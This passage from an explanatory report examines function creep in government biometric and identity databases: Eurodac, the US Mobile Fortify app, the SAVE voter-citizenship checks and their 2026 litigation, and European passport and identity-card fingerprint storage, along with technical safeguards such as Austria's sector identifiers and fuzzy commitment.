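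Data protection authorities had a formal role in making the law and now have one in supervising how it is applied. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, delivered opinions on the reform in 2016 and 2020. It must have eu-LISA's handling of the data audited at least every three years, while national authorities supervise their own countries' use of it.

### Whether an open expansion is function creep

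Eurodac has clearly changed in kind. A fingerprint that once helped decide which country would hear an asylum claim can now help the police identify a suspect or an immigration office deport someone. Whether this is function creep under Koops's definition depends on whether the people behind the change acknowledged it.

Legislators made the main changes to Eurodac openly. The European Parliament and Council called police access "a further development to the original purpose of Eurodac" and accepted that it limited the right to private life. The law states the new purposes in its first article. Critics could see what the law would do, and Steve Peers published a detailed critique before ministers held their final vote, but the critics did not persuade legislators. Two years then passed between adoption and launch.

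The process was less open than the final text. Negotiators kept an early agreement secret for years, according to Vavoula, and the Commission presented its changes as scattered amendments that were hard to follow. At least one change fits the idea of function creep better than the rest. The 2013 law barred countries from giving intelligence services access to Eurodac, but the 2024 law leaves out that exclusion. Its preamble doesn't mention the omission, so a reader would have to compare the two laws to notice it.

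Eurodac also shows the ratchet effect Koops describes. In 2005 the Commission wrote that the threshold for police access to Eurodac must always be "significantly higher" than for criminal databases, because Eurodac covers people with no criminal record. The preamble to the 2024 law repeats this view but also promises the police "broader and simpler access".

Vavoula raises a different problem, "information creep". Someone who gave fingerprints for an asylum claim in 2018 could face deportation in 2027 because of that record, although nobody told them in 2018 that it could be used this way. Public debate does little to help people in this position, because they had to give their fingerprints, most could not vote for the legislators who changed the rules, and they may never have heard of the new law.

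So most of Eurodac's expansion was not function creep, although the change for intelligence services comes close. The expansion does show where purpose limitation falls short. The 2024 law forbids officials to use Eurodac for purposes other than those in a list of EU laws, and requires penalties for violations. This may restrain an official who wants to search for another reason, but it doesn't stop legislators from adding to the list.

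## United States: traveller photographs and benefit records put to new uses

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made two large expansions without a vote in Congress, whereas EU legislators voted on the changes to Eurodac. DHS gave immigration agents a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that uses face matching built for checking travellers at the border. It also linked SAVE, a system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits, to the Social Security records of most Americans, and encouraged states to run their voter rolls through SAVE.

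SAVE holds no biometrics, but this section includes it because opponents challenged it in court under the Privacy Act of 1974, the nearest American equivalent to purpose limitation.

### From the departure gate to the street

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that staffs the border, runs a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service. Before an international flight, CBP gathers passport, visa and earlier border photographs of the people booked on it. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and the software looks for a match among only the few hundred faces gathered for that flight.

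In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using the same service through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. ICE is the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to be searched. It can also capture fingerprints through the camera. According to user material that 404 Media obtained, the search covers about 200 million images.

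If the search finds a match, the phone shows the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. If not, the agent does not learn who the person is, but the government still keeps the new photograph. The table compares the two uses. The airport column is based on CBP's published privacy assessment of the service, and the street column on the user material and an internal DHS privacy document that 404 Media published in autumn 2025.

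| | Airport gate | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scanned | Passengers on an international flight | Anyone an agent encounters |
| Images searched | A few hundred, for that flight | About 200 million |
| Right to refuse | US citizens may show a passport to an officer instead | None |
| How long a US citizen's new photograph is kept | Up to 12 hours | 15 years, with or without a match |

DHS acknowledged in the internal document that agents might photograph US citizens, because they often do not know a person's citizenship when they first meet them. So citizens, who can decline to be photographed at an airport, cannot decline on the street.

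A search of 200 million images also creates far more chances for a false match than a search of one flight's passengers, and the consequences depend on how much weight agents give the result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status that an agent could trust over a birth certificate. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that agents had scanned a woman in Oregon twice and the app had given two different names, both wrong. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it is hard to reconcile with treating a match as definitive.

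### The privacy review and the department's defence

The internal document was a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that officials use to decide whether a system needs a more detailed privacy impact assessment. DHS did not carry out a privacy impact assessment for the app before agents started using it. CBP's older assessment of the Traveler Verification Service was a poor substitute because it dealt with travellers at a known place and time, most of whom carried passports. In Kenya, the lack of an impact assessment was enough for a judge to quash the rollout of a national identity card.

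DHS defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status accurately. In an early 2026 statement, it said the app used a deliberately high matching threshold, searched only limited CBP immigration data and did not scrape social media. It added that the app was subject to formal privacy oversight and that no court had restricted it. DHS gave neither the threshold nor an error rate there, so outsiders could not judge how many false matches to expect.

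The department could also argue that border photographs were always meant for enforcing immigration law. That argument is fair for a visitor who has overstayed a visa, but weaker for a citizen, whom ICE has no power to deport. Most Americans could have learned about the change only from leaked emails, which makes Mobile Fortify a clearer case of function creep than most of what happened to Eurodac.

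### How widely agents use the app

On 12 January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over its immigration enforcement campaign in the Chicago area, including the face scans. They alleged that agents had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. That figure counts uses, so it does not show how many different people agents scanned or how many matches were wrong.

Agents also used the app in Minnesota, where DHS deployed thousands of immigration officers in early 2026. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes face recognition as integral to that operation. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure does not show how many began with a scan.

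ICE plans to give local police an app that would let them check a person's immigration status from a photograph. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) cites internal documents describing the app and reports that more than a thousand agencies could get it. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states, and the size of the database at 250 million. Local officers meet many more people than ICE agents do, mostly for reasons unconnected with immigration, so a driver stopped for speeding could have their face checked against border photographs.

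Information may also be flowing from the street back to the border. In July 2026 three people who had watched immigration agents at work sued DHS. They allege that the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). The revocations could have another cause. But Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from Maine show ICE's data on people can feed into CBP's screening, so the route the observers suspect does exist.

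### What the Privacy Act requires

In the 1960s officials proposed a federal data centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably under their Social Security number. The public outcry led to hearings in Congress and eventually to the Privacy Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) because the case concerned whether DHS had built something similar.

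The Act bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record without their consent, even to another agency, unless an exception applies. One exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". This is close to the European rule on purpose limitation, but each agency draws up its own list of routine uses. An agency that wants to share records in a new way can add a routine use to its list, and anyone who thinks the new use is incompatible has to challenge it in court.

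The notice rules are supposed to make such changes visible. When an agency sets up or revises a system of records, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must state whose records the system holds, where they come from, who will use them and why, and how people can see and contest their own. The agency must give the public at least 30 days to comment on any new use and must inform Congress.

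In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, the automated comparison of records from different agencies. Agencies now need a written agreement before disclosing records for a matching programme. Congress also stated that the law did not authorise a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' systems.

The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so for decades it had limited relevance to SAVE, which mostly held records on immigrants.

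### How SAVE became a voter check

The government created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1987 so that agencies paying unemployment or health benefits could check an applicant's immigration status. Election officials could also use it but rarely did, according to Friedman and Orey's *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (2026). Officials had to pay for each query and supply an immigration number they seldom had.

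In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. The court identified three main changes:

| | Before May 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mainly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Also citizens by birth |
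| Records searched | Immigration-related records at DHS and the State and Justice Departments, using an immigration number | Also Social Security records, using a full or partial Social Security number |
| Size of a search | One person at a time | A whole list at once |

To check its voters, a county uploads a spreadsheet to SAVE with their names, dates of birth and either their full Social Security numbers or the last four digits. SAVE passes these details to the Social Security Administration, whose system reports whether they match a record, whether the record lists the person as a citizen, and whether the person has died. If the record shows a living citizen, the check ends. If it suggests the person is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems, and a DHS analyst reviews the case if those searches do not settle the person's status. Without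 an immigration number, SAVE requests more information from the county. Under the standard agreement, election offices are to ask anyone whom SAVE does not confirm as a citizen for proof of citizenship.

The Social Security Administration's citizenship field is the weak point. An immigrant who gets a Social Security card and later becomes a citizen does not have to report the change until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so their record may list them as a non-citizen for decades. Kenya's refugee records misled officials in much the same way.

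In internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025, DHS staff recorded that the modified SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that gaps in Social Security data could produce false results. The department published the required notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, only on 31 October 2025, after the first court hearing and five months after the launch. The notice included a new routine use that covered the sharing already under way. DHS invited comments but put the modified system into effect immediately.

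### The June 2026 ruling

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the system that November because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through it, and some League members received letters.

Four naturalised citizens in Texas with out-of-date Social Security records gave sworn statements after the state told them to prove their citizenship or lose their voter registration. Two sent proof and stayed on the roll. The other two had their registrations cancelled and were still off the roll when they made their statements. At least one of them had not known about the cancellation.

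On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the overhaul was unlawful on three grounds. It broke a ban in the Social Security Act on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. It violated the Privacy Act because the agencies had shared data in ways the Act did not allow and had skipped the notice procedure. It was also arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. She voided the modified system and the notices that DHS and the Social Security Administration had issued for it.

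Sooknanan also had to decide whether sharing data could itself count as an injury, since federal courts hear challenges to a policy only from people it has harmed. She compared it with three wrongs long recognised in common law: intruding on someone's private affairs, breaking a confidence and defamation. Breaking a confidence is the most relevant to function creep, because people had given the Social Security Administration their details to get a number and expected it to use them only for that purpose. If higher courts accept this reasoning, a person could challenge the reuse of a record without waiting to lose a benefit or a vote because of it.

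The government switched off the modified system and asked for a stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) refused on 8 July, noting again that DHS itself had recognised the breach of the Privacy Act.

By then a federal court in Florida had issued a conflicting order. Florida had sued DHS in 2024 because the old SAVE could not answer most of its requests, and Iowa, Indiana and Ohio later joined the case. DHS settled in November 2025 by promising to keep the new search functions. On 7 July 2026 the Florida court ordered it to keep that promise, so DHS restored some functions for those four states and left them off for everyone else. The settlement made the contested new use harder to undo because DHS now had a duty to other governments to continue it.

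### The appeals

On 4 September, the federal appeals court in Washington refused the next request for a stay by two votes to one (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

The majority agreed that voters faced a real risk of injury. On the merits, it relied only on the Social Security Act and did not rule on the Privacy Act. It held that the government had raised its arguments about the Social Security Act too late, and that they were wrong anyway. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. He thought that the system probably complied with the Social Security Act, that the court should excuse the late arguments, and that the other grounds for the June ruling were unlikely to survive an appeal.

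Four days later the government went to the Supreme Court. In the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), it made several arguments:

- A 1996 law requires DHS to answer states that ask about someone's citizenship. It also forbids restrictions on sharing such information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, which the government read as overriding the privacy statutes.
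- The Privacy Act allows court orders against an agency only in limited situations, and opponents cannot avoid those limits by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The ban in the Social Security Act covers only records obtained under laws passed since October 1990, and the agency collects Social Security numbers under an older law.
- SAVE never declares that anyone is not a citizen. It only reports that it could not confirm citizenship, so any harm to voters comes from the states.

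The last argument is only partly right about how SAVE works. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, SAVE may report after a manual review that someone is a lawful permanent resident, who is by definition not a citizen. States do decide whom to remove, but Texas sent its letters because of SAVE's results, and a citizen who missed the letter could lose her registration without any official having found that she was not a citizen. The argument based on the 1996 law is more serious. Congress did tell DHS to answer such questions, and the old SAVE often could not. But a duty to answer a state's question does not obviously include permission to search every other agency's files for the answer. On the government's reading, an agency could use a broad clause from 1996 to get around a privacy law passed to prevent this kind of linking.

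The Supreme Court granted the stay on 25 September 2026, by six votes to three. The majority noted that federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but still lets them investigate individual voters. Sooknanan's order prevented DHS from helping with those checks, which in the majority's view hindered the proper running of the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the dissenters, criticised the majority's "omission of any consideration of the harms" that might follow, such as states cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026).

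The stay does not settle whether the system is lawful, but it was a bad sign for the challengers because the court normally grants one only to a party that is likely to win. The judges divided throughout by the party of the president who nominated them. President Biden nominated the judge who struck the system down. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* notes that the two judges in the majority on the appeals panel were President Obama's nominees and Katsas was President Trump's.

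The Privacy Act did not prevent the expansion. DHS launched the system without the notice that its own staff considered necessary, and millions of checks took place before a court intervened. The one court order that enforced the Act was in effect for about three months and was suspended before the election for which officials wanted the data.

### What is known about errors

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025. It had flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential non-citizens. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of at least 67 million registrations scanned.

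Results from individual states are similar in scale. The Texas Tribune found that seven states with a combined 35 million registered voters had identified about 4,200 people as non-citizens, some of them in error. Friedman and Orey report that a Utah audit of more than two million records found 27 non-citizens and 25 likely ones.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, the Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy on 7 December 2026. Stella (2026) reports in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of voters in the data the study examined, and that 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens. The researchers think the true share is probably higher. The detailed data came from four jurisdictions. The one-in-five figure applies only to voters SAVE flagged, although Nissenbaum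 (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, says SAVE misidentified one in five American voters.

If 22% of the 28,635 people flagged nationally were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 6,300 people, or roughly one in 10,000 of the voters it checked. This estimate is rough because four jurisdictions may not represent 26 states. Non-citizens on the rolls are so rare that a system can be right about almost every voter and still be wrong about a fifth of those it flags, so both sides can quote accurate figures. The think tank therefore concluded that SAVE works well as a first screen but poorly as the only evidence of a person's citizenship.

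Local results vary, partly because the numbers are small. SAVE flagged three voters in Duval County, Texas, all of them citizens. It flagged 97 in Travis County, which includes Austin. Officials there found that at least 10% were citizens and that the share was probably as high as 21%, PBS News reported. The Washington Times (2026) gives a much higher figure for Travis County, 65 voters whose citizenship the state's Department of Public Safety had already verified. The Fulcrum puts that number at 11, which is closer to the county's lower estimate.

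Texas could have avoided some of these errors with records it already had. According to The Fulcrum, the state sent counties a list of 2,724 flagged voters without first checking it against the Department of Public Safety's files, where some people had shown proof of citizenship. As with the ration shops in Jharkhand, much depended on whether an official had to investigate before someone lost a right. Cancelling the registrations of people who do not reply also hides errors, since a citizen who does not reply looks the same in the statistics as a non-citizen.

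### After the stay

The Supreme Court's decision came less than six weeks before the November 2026 midterms, when the 90-day rule already blocked mass removals in most states. By late September, the search for non-citizen voters had not produced purges large enough to affect the election results, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Now that the elections are over, the rule no longer applies, and states have more freedom to act on SAVE's results.

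Officials have also put the linked records to further uses. DHS is compiling lists of the adult citizens in each state, and NPR notes that the stay lets it use the new SAVE to do so. In August 2026 the department began its own search for non-citizens on state rolls. A federal whistleblower called that search rushed and full of errors, while DHS said it was working diligently and professionally. Even while the June order was in force, the government told the courts that DHS officials were still using Social Security data in certain cases to investigate possible illegal voting.

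In a second December report, the Bipartisan Policy Center argued that election offices could not rely on SAVE in the long term without explicit authority from Congress. It proposed adapting a system that the Social Security Administration built in 2004 to verify people who register to vote with a Social Security number. That system does not check citizenship, and the think tank wants Congress, rather than a president, to decide that it should.

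## Passports and identity cards in Europe: where the biometrics are stored

An EU regulation of 2004 requires most member states to put a facial image and two fingerprints on the chip in every passport. It lets each country decide whether the government also keeps a copy. In 2015, in a case brought by Dutch citizens who had refused to give fingerprints, the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation does not require countries to guarantee that they will use the data only for passports. European governments have therefore collected similar data but stored it in very different ways.

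| | Fingerprints | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | None on passports; the government destroyed its identity register in 2011 | Central passport database, which police can have searched by face |
| Netherlands | On the chip; municipalities delete their copy after handing over the document | Municipalities keep them with the application for 11 years |
| Germany | On the chip; the issuing office deletes its copy at handover | Local registers, from which agencies can retrieve a picture automatically |
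| France | On the chip and in a central file, though identity card applicants can refuse long-term digital storage | Central file |

The public arguments were mostly about fingerprints, and only France ended up with a lasting store of them. All four countries kept the photographs.

### Britain's identity register

The UK's *Identity Cards Act 2006* required ministers to set up a National Identity Register so that people could prove who they were and others could check their identity "wherever that is necessary in the public interest". The Act defined the public interest as national security, preventing crime, immigration control, stopping illegal work, and efficient public services. Purpose limitation would have done little to restrain the register, because its original purposes already covered almost anything a later government wanted to do with it.

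The register could hold all of a person's current and past addresses and the numbers other agencies had assigned to them. Officials could require fingerprints and "other biometric information". They could create an entry for someone who had never applied, if they already had the information. Registration was nominally voluntary, but ministers could designate other official documents, and anyone who applied for one would then have to register. If ministers designated passports, passport applicants could decline the identity card itself only until January 2010.

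The coalition government that took office in May 2010 cancelled the scheme before it had got that far. UK Parliament's *Identity Documents Act 2010* repealed the earlier law, and section 3 gave ministers two months to destroy everything in the register, a deadline they met. The government news release *ID card database destroyed* (2011) describes the wiping and shredding of about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes, which held the details of 15,000 cardholders. *Cancellation of the ID card scheme and destruction of the National Identity Register* (Green, 2011), a statement by the minister responsible, puts the cost of decommissioning and destruction at £375,000, or £25 per cardholder. Ending and changing the suppliers' contracts cost another £2.25 million.

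Green also gave Parliament the contractors' destruction certificates. Each certificate covers only the equipment that a contractor received, so it can't prove that nobody had made another copy. But destroying the backups removed the most obvious other copies. Britain could destroy the data easily because, as in Jamaica, hardly anyone depended on the scheme yet.

The destruction did not affect foreign residents, whose biometric permits came under a separate 2007 law, or the passport database. The 2010 Act preserved the power to check the information people supply with a passport application.

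### Why the Netherlands stopped storing fingerprints

From September 2009, Dutch citizens had to give fingerprints for a passport or an identity card. Municipalities kept the prints, and the plan was to move them eventually into a central database that investigators might also use, according to The Press' *Olé! Fingerprint storage is passé* (2011).

In April 2011 the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament that storage had to stop. Campaigners had objected on privacy grounds, but Donner's main reason was technical. In a written answer, Donner (2011) confirmed that he had found the stored prints unsuitable for verification and, for the same reason, for identification. In an explanation quoted by Computable, he said that no international standard existed for judging the quality of a print, and that the thousands of municipal employees who worked on applications were not fingerprint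 specialists. He added that matching was probabilistic, so some uncertainty would always remain.

Donner stopped the storage of fingerprints in municipal records, although the Dutch decision is often described as the end of a central fingerprint database. The Dutch State (2014) told a court that the rules on central fingerprint storage had never come into force and that a later amendment had withdrawn them. Other provisions, for a central register of travel documents, remained in law but unused. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2014), the government had paused the register project and promised to take no irreversible steps without involving the lower house.

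From 23 June 2011, Dutch municipalities could keep fingerprints only until they handed over the document, instead of for 11 years, according to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. An act of December 2013, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Paspoortwet* (2014), wrote the end of storage into law.

An objection based on poor technology no longer holds once the technology improves, and Donner had said that storage would stop "for now". The Dutch government's later draft bill, *Wijziging van de Paspoortwet*, proposed a central facility for processing faces, signatures and fingerprints.

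### France's two central files

In March 2012 the French parliament passed a law on identity protection that would have created a central file on almost the whole population. Officials could have searched it by fingerprint when issuing documents, and investigators could have done so for certain offences with the permission of a prosecutor or judge.

In *Décision n° 2012-652 DC du 22 mars 2012*, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down article 5 of the law, which created the biometric file, and article 10, which gave police and gendarmes access for counter-terrorism and national security. Later accounts sometimes suggest that the law lost only its police provisions. The judges accepted that fighting document fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the file disproportionate because of the combination of the sensitivity of the data, the number of people covered,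 the technical design, and the conditions for consulting it. They noted that people leave fingerprints behind without meaning to, so a fingerprint file can be compared with traces from anywhere. They also objected that the design allowed searches for purposes other than checking someone's identity. The version that took effect, published in the Journal officiel as *Loi no 2012-410 du 27 mars 2012*, still provided for a chip in the document.

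Four years later the government created a central file by decree. The decree, dated 28 October 2016, extended the existing passport database, TES (*titres électroniques sécurisés*, or secure electronic documents), to identity cards. TES would eventually cover about 60 million people.

The interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, explained the design to a parliamentary committee (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, ministre de l'Intérieur*, 2016). TES has three compartments: one for the name and other written details, one for the photograph and two fingerprints, and one for supporting documents. A one-way link connects the first two, so an official can look up fingerprints from a name but not a name from a fingerprint. Cazeneuve said that identifying someone from biometrics alone was therefore legally and technically impossible. He added that a future government could not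 change this by decree, because it would need a new law and a change to the constitution.

State auditors contradicted the technical half of this claim in January 2017. They judged the general design compatible with the sensitivity of the data but concluded that TES "can technically be diverted to identification", as quoted in *Fichier TES* (2017), a statement by the government's digital advisory council, the Conseil national du numérique. Henri Verdier, one of the two agency heads responsible, explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune de M. Guillaume Poupard* (2017) that whoever controls the source code can take a system apart and rebuild it another way. He also said that the auditors had found no sign that anyone was planning to do this.

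The auditors also found that storing biometrics centrally was of no direct use in managing identity cards at the time. The centrally stored fingerprints were used only to answer requests from criminal investigators.

### How police use the French file

The police can identify someone despite a one-way link if they can guess a few names. *Observations complémentaires* (2025), a filing by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net with the French data protection authority, describes the records of one such case. The police wanted to identify a person suspected of taking part in an unlawful gathering, resisting an officer and refusing to give fingerprints.

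An officer started with a name the suspect had apparently given in custody. The local prefecture sent the passport application under that name, with the photograph and a scanned phone bill. The agency that produces the documents sent the fingerprints and noted that the application was in TES. Investigators then read five names off a letterbox and asked for the identity card files of three of those people. One file contained a photograph and a rent receipt listing the tenants. The officer compared the photograph with video from the police station and concluded that both showed the same person.

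The police used names to look up pictures in TES, as its design allows. With a short list of names, they got what a search by face or fingerprint would have given them, though nobody ran such a search.

La Quadrature du Net argues that this use is unlawful because the decree's only listed purposes are issuing documents, detecting forgeries and, since 2021, fighting identity theft. The ministry has a plausible answer, because the code of criminal procedure lets investigators demand information from public bodies. Since 2023 the code has expressly allowed prosecutors to give general authorisation for requests about suspects' identity documents. Cazeneuve had also told parliament that answering judicial requests was one reason for having a database, although most of his examples were dead people, such as the victims or perpetrators of attacks. Someone who read only the decree would not have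 learned of this use, even though it was not secret.

### The weak link

French senators had proposed a stronger technical barrier in 2012, which the Sénat called the "weak link" and valued because it was irreversible. The system would divide the population into large groups and record only which group a person's fingerprints belonged to. An official could then check whether an applicant's print belonged to the right group, but could never identify one person from a print alone.

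If 60 million people are divided into 6,000 groups of 10,000, an impostor who is already enrolled has a 1 in 6,000 chance of being in the victim's group. The computer must also compare the impostor's print with 10,000 others, which gives about a 1% chance of an accidental match at one false match per million comparisons. The check would therefore catch roughly 99% of impostors. A detective searching with an unknown fingerprint would get at least 10,000 names.

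The version of the law that reached the constitutional court did not use the weak link, which would have been harder to reverse than the one-way link in TES. TES keeps the information that connects fingerprints to names but has no route from a fingerprint back to a name. A weak link does not keep that information, so officials would have to collect it again, although they could do so gradually as people renewed their documents. But the weak link would not have protected someone whose name a detective already had, for example from a letterbox. A detective with a fingerprint and three names could check each name's group and rule out almost everyone who was innocent.

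### Germany's local registers

Germany's Passport Act forbids a nationwide database of passport biometrics. The issuing office must delete its copy of the fingerprints by the time it hands over the passport. But thousands of local offices keep the photographs in their passport and identity card registers.

In July 2017, Germany amended its law to give the police, customs investigators and intelligence services wide powers to retrieve passport and identity card photographs automatically, which earlier law had allowed only in narrower circumstances. An officer who knows whose picture to ask for can now get it without a local official considering the request. Germany still bans a central database, but these agencies now have some of the convenience of one.

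The ban still prevents anyone from identifying an unknown face by searching all the German registers at once, because no national index of templates exists. To build one, an agency would have to copy the pictures, which would plainly conflict with the Act. However, a German investigator with a list of names can fetch the pictures one by one, as the French police can.

### Keeping the fingerprints on the document

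When a country stores fingerprints only on the chip, the issuing office captures two prints and sends them to the manufacturer, who writes them to the chip. The office deletes its copy once the holder collects the document. At a border, the passport reader must present a digital certificate showing that the issuing country has authorised it. The chip then releases the stored prints, the traveller puts a finger on a scanner, and the reader compares the scan with the stored prints.

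Storing fingerprints only on the documents people carry prevents a search of the whole population, because the prints are not held in one place. A document reader that is badly secured or dishonestly operated can still copy them, and the protection does not cover the photograph, which governments usually also keep elsewhere.

Comparison on the card gives more protection. The reader turns the fresh print into a template and sends it to the card. The card's own processor compares the two templates and reports whether they match, so the stored template never leaves the card. The reader still receives the fresh print, though, and can record when and where the person used the card. It also has to verify that the card is genuine, because a forged card could report a match for anyone. EU passports release their prints instead, so that readers in other countries can use them.

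Cazeneuve opposed relying on a chip because of fraud. A man who steals the identity card of someone he resembles can ask for a renewal, and if the government has no earlier fingerprints to compare with his, he may receive a genuine card in the other person's name. Cazeneuve called this the main method of identity fraud. Relying on a chip also means that people who lose their card have to prove their identity from the beginning. He estimated that chips would have added more than €100 million to the cost of the reform.

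The argument about stolen cards is good, but it supports keeping some record for comparison, which need not be a full central set of fingerprints. A weak link would catch most of these impostors. An old photograph would too, unless the impostor closely resembles the cardholder. The auditors' finding also weakens the argument, because in early 2017 France was not yet using fingerprints to issue identity cards.

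### The EU court's 2024 ruling

A 2019 EU regulation extended compulsory fingerprints from passports to national identity cards. The Netherlands had dropped fingerprints from its card under a decree in Staatsblad (2014), but restored them in 2021 because of the EU rule.

A German citizen asked the city of Wiesbaden for an identity card without fingerprints, and the city refused. The Court of Justice decided the case, *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden*, on 21 March 2024. It held that compulsory fingerprints limit the rights to privacy and data protection but that the limit is justified. Fingerprints make cards harder to forge and help show that a card belongs to the person presenting it. A photograph alone is less reliable because faces change with age, illness or surgery.

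The Court based its reasoning partly on where the fingerprints are stored. Under the regulation, they stay on a card that the holder keeps. An office that holds a copy to produce the card must normally delete it when the holder collects the card, and in any case within 90 days. The Court also noted that the regulation provides no legal basis for a national fingerprint database. But the regulation does not forbid one, so a country can still create one under its own law, as France did.

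The Court nevertheless declared the regulation invalid because legislators had not used the correct procedure, which required a unanimous vote of the member states' governments. To avoid disruption, the judges left the regulation in force until a replacement took effect, by the end of 2026 at the latest. The governments adopted one in June 2025.

The German court had also asked whether EU legislators should have carried out a data protection impact assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that they did not have to, because the duty applies to organisations that process personal data, and passing a law does not involve processing such data. Kenya's High Court could enforce a similar duty because the defendant there was the government running the system.

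### A different number in every office

Storing biometrics on a chip does not stop officials from linking a person's records through a number that appears in every government database. Austria prevents them from doing this directly by giving each person a different, sector-specific identifier in each area of government.

Under Austria's E-Government Act of 2004, a central authority takes a resident's number in the population register and encrypts it with a secret key. The result is a source number, which ordinary offices may not keep in their files. For each area of government, a computer then combines the source number with a short code for that area and applies a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse:

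sector number = hash(source number + sector code)

Suppose Anna's source number is 4711 (real ones are much longer), and the codes for taxes and health are SA and GH. Hashing "4711+SA" might give x7Qp, and hashing "4711+GH" might give 9mTz. The tax office always files Anna under x7Qp, so its records stay consistent, while a hospital files her under 9mTz. Someone who steals both databases cannot tell from these identifiers that they refer to the same person. The original specification used the hash function SHA-1.

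If the tax office has good reason to ask the health administration about Anna, the central authority can give it her health number in encrypted form. The tax office passes the number on but cannot read it, because only the health administration can decrypt it. Offices must request each such link, which they would not need to do with a shared number like Aadhaar's.

The method blocks the silent joining of records by number, but not by name, date of birth and address, which together identify most people. It also depends on the conduct of the central authority, which can calculate everyone's numbers in every sector. The protection weakens if two sectors hold photographs, because face recognition software could match Anna's tax record with her health record without using either number.

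### Protecting the template

Engineers have looked for ways to protect biometrics as Austria protects identity numbers. A well-protected template should not reveal the face or fingerprint it was made from. Two organisations should hold different templates of the same person, and nobody should be able to match them. Because people cannot replace their fingers, an organisation should be able to cancel a stolen template and issue a new one.

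An ordinary hash function doesn't work here because two scans of the same eye always differ slightly, and changing one bit of the input changes the whole result. Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg published one solution, the fuzzy commitment, in 1999. It uses an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that a computer can repair small mistakes.

In a simplified example, the iris code has only six bits, 101100. At enrolment the system picks a random secret, say 10, and writes each bit three times to get 111000. It then compares this string with the iris code position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 010100. The system stores that result and a hash of the secret, and deletes the iris code.

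Later, a scan of the same eye produces 100100, which has one wrong bit. The system combines this with the stored string in the same way and gets 110000. It splits the result into 110 and 000 and takes the majority in each group, which gives 10. The hash of 10 matches the stored hash, so the system accepts the person. A scan of a stranger's eye would contain too many errors, so the majority vote would give the wrong secret. Real codes are far longer, since anybody could guess a two-bit secret.

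A thief who steals such a database learns much less than from ordinary templates, and two agencies that use different random secrets cannot simply compare their files, though some versions leak enough information to link records. But the method gives little protection against the agency that runs the system. An official with an unknown iris scan can still search the database, more slowly than usual, by trying the scan on every record until one accepts it.

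Template protection also doesn't protect stored images, because software can make an unprotected template from them at any time. Passport offices keep photographs because they have to print them, and TES stores images of fingerprints. Verdier suggested that TES could keep only the minutiae, the points where a fingerprint's ridges end or divide. That would reduce what a thief could take, but a computer can search by minutiae too.

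### Access logs

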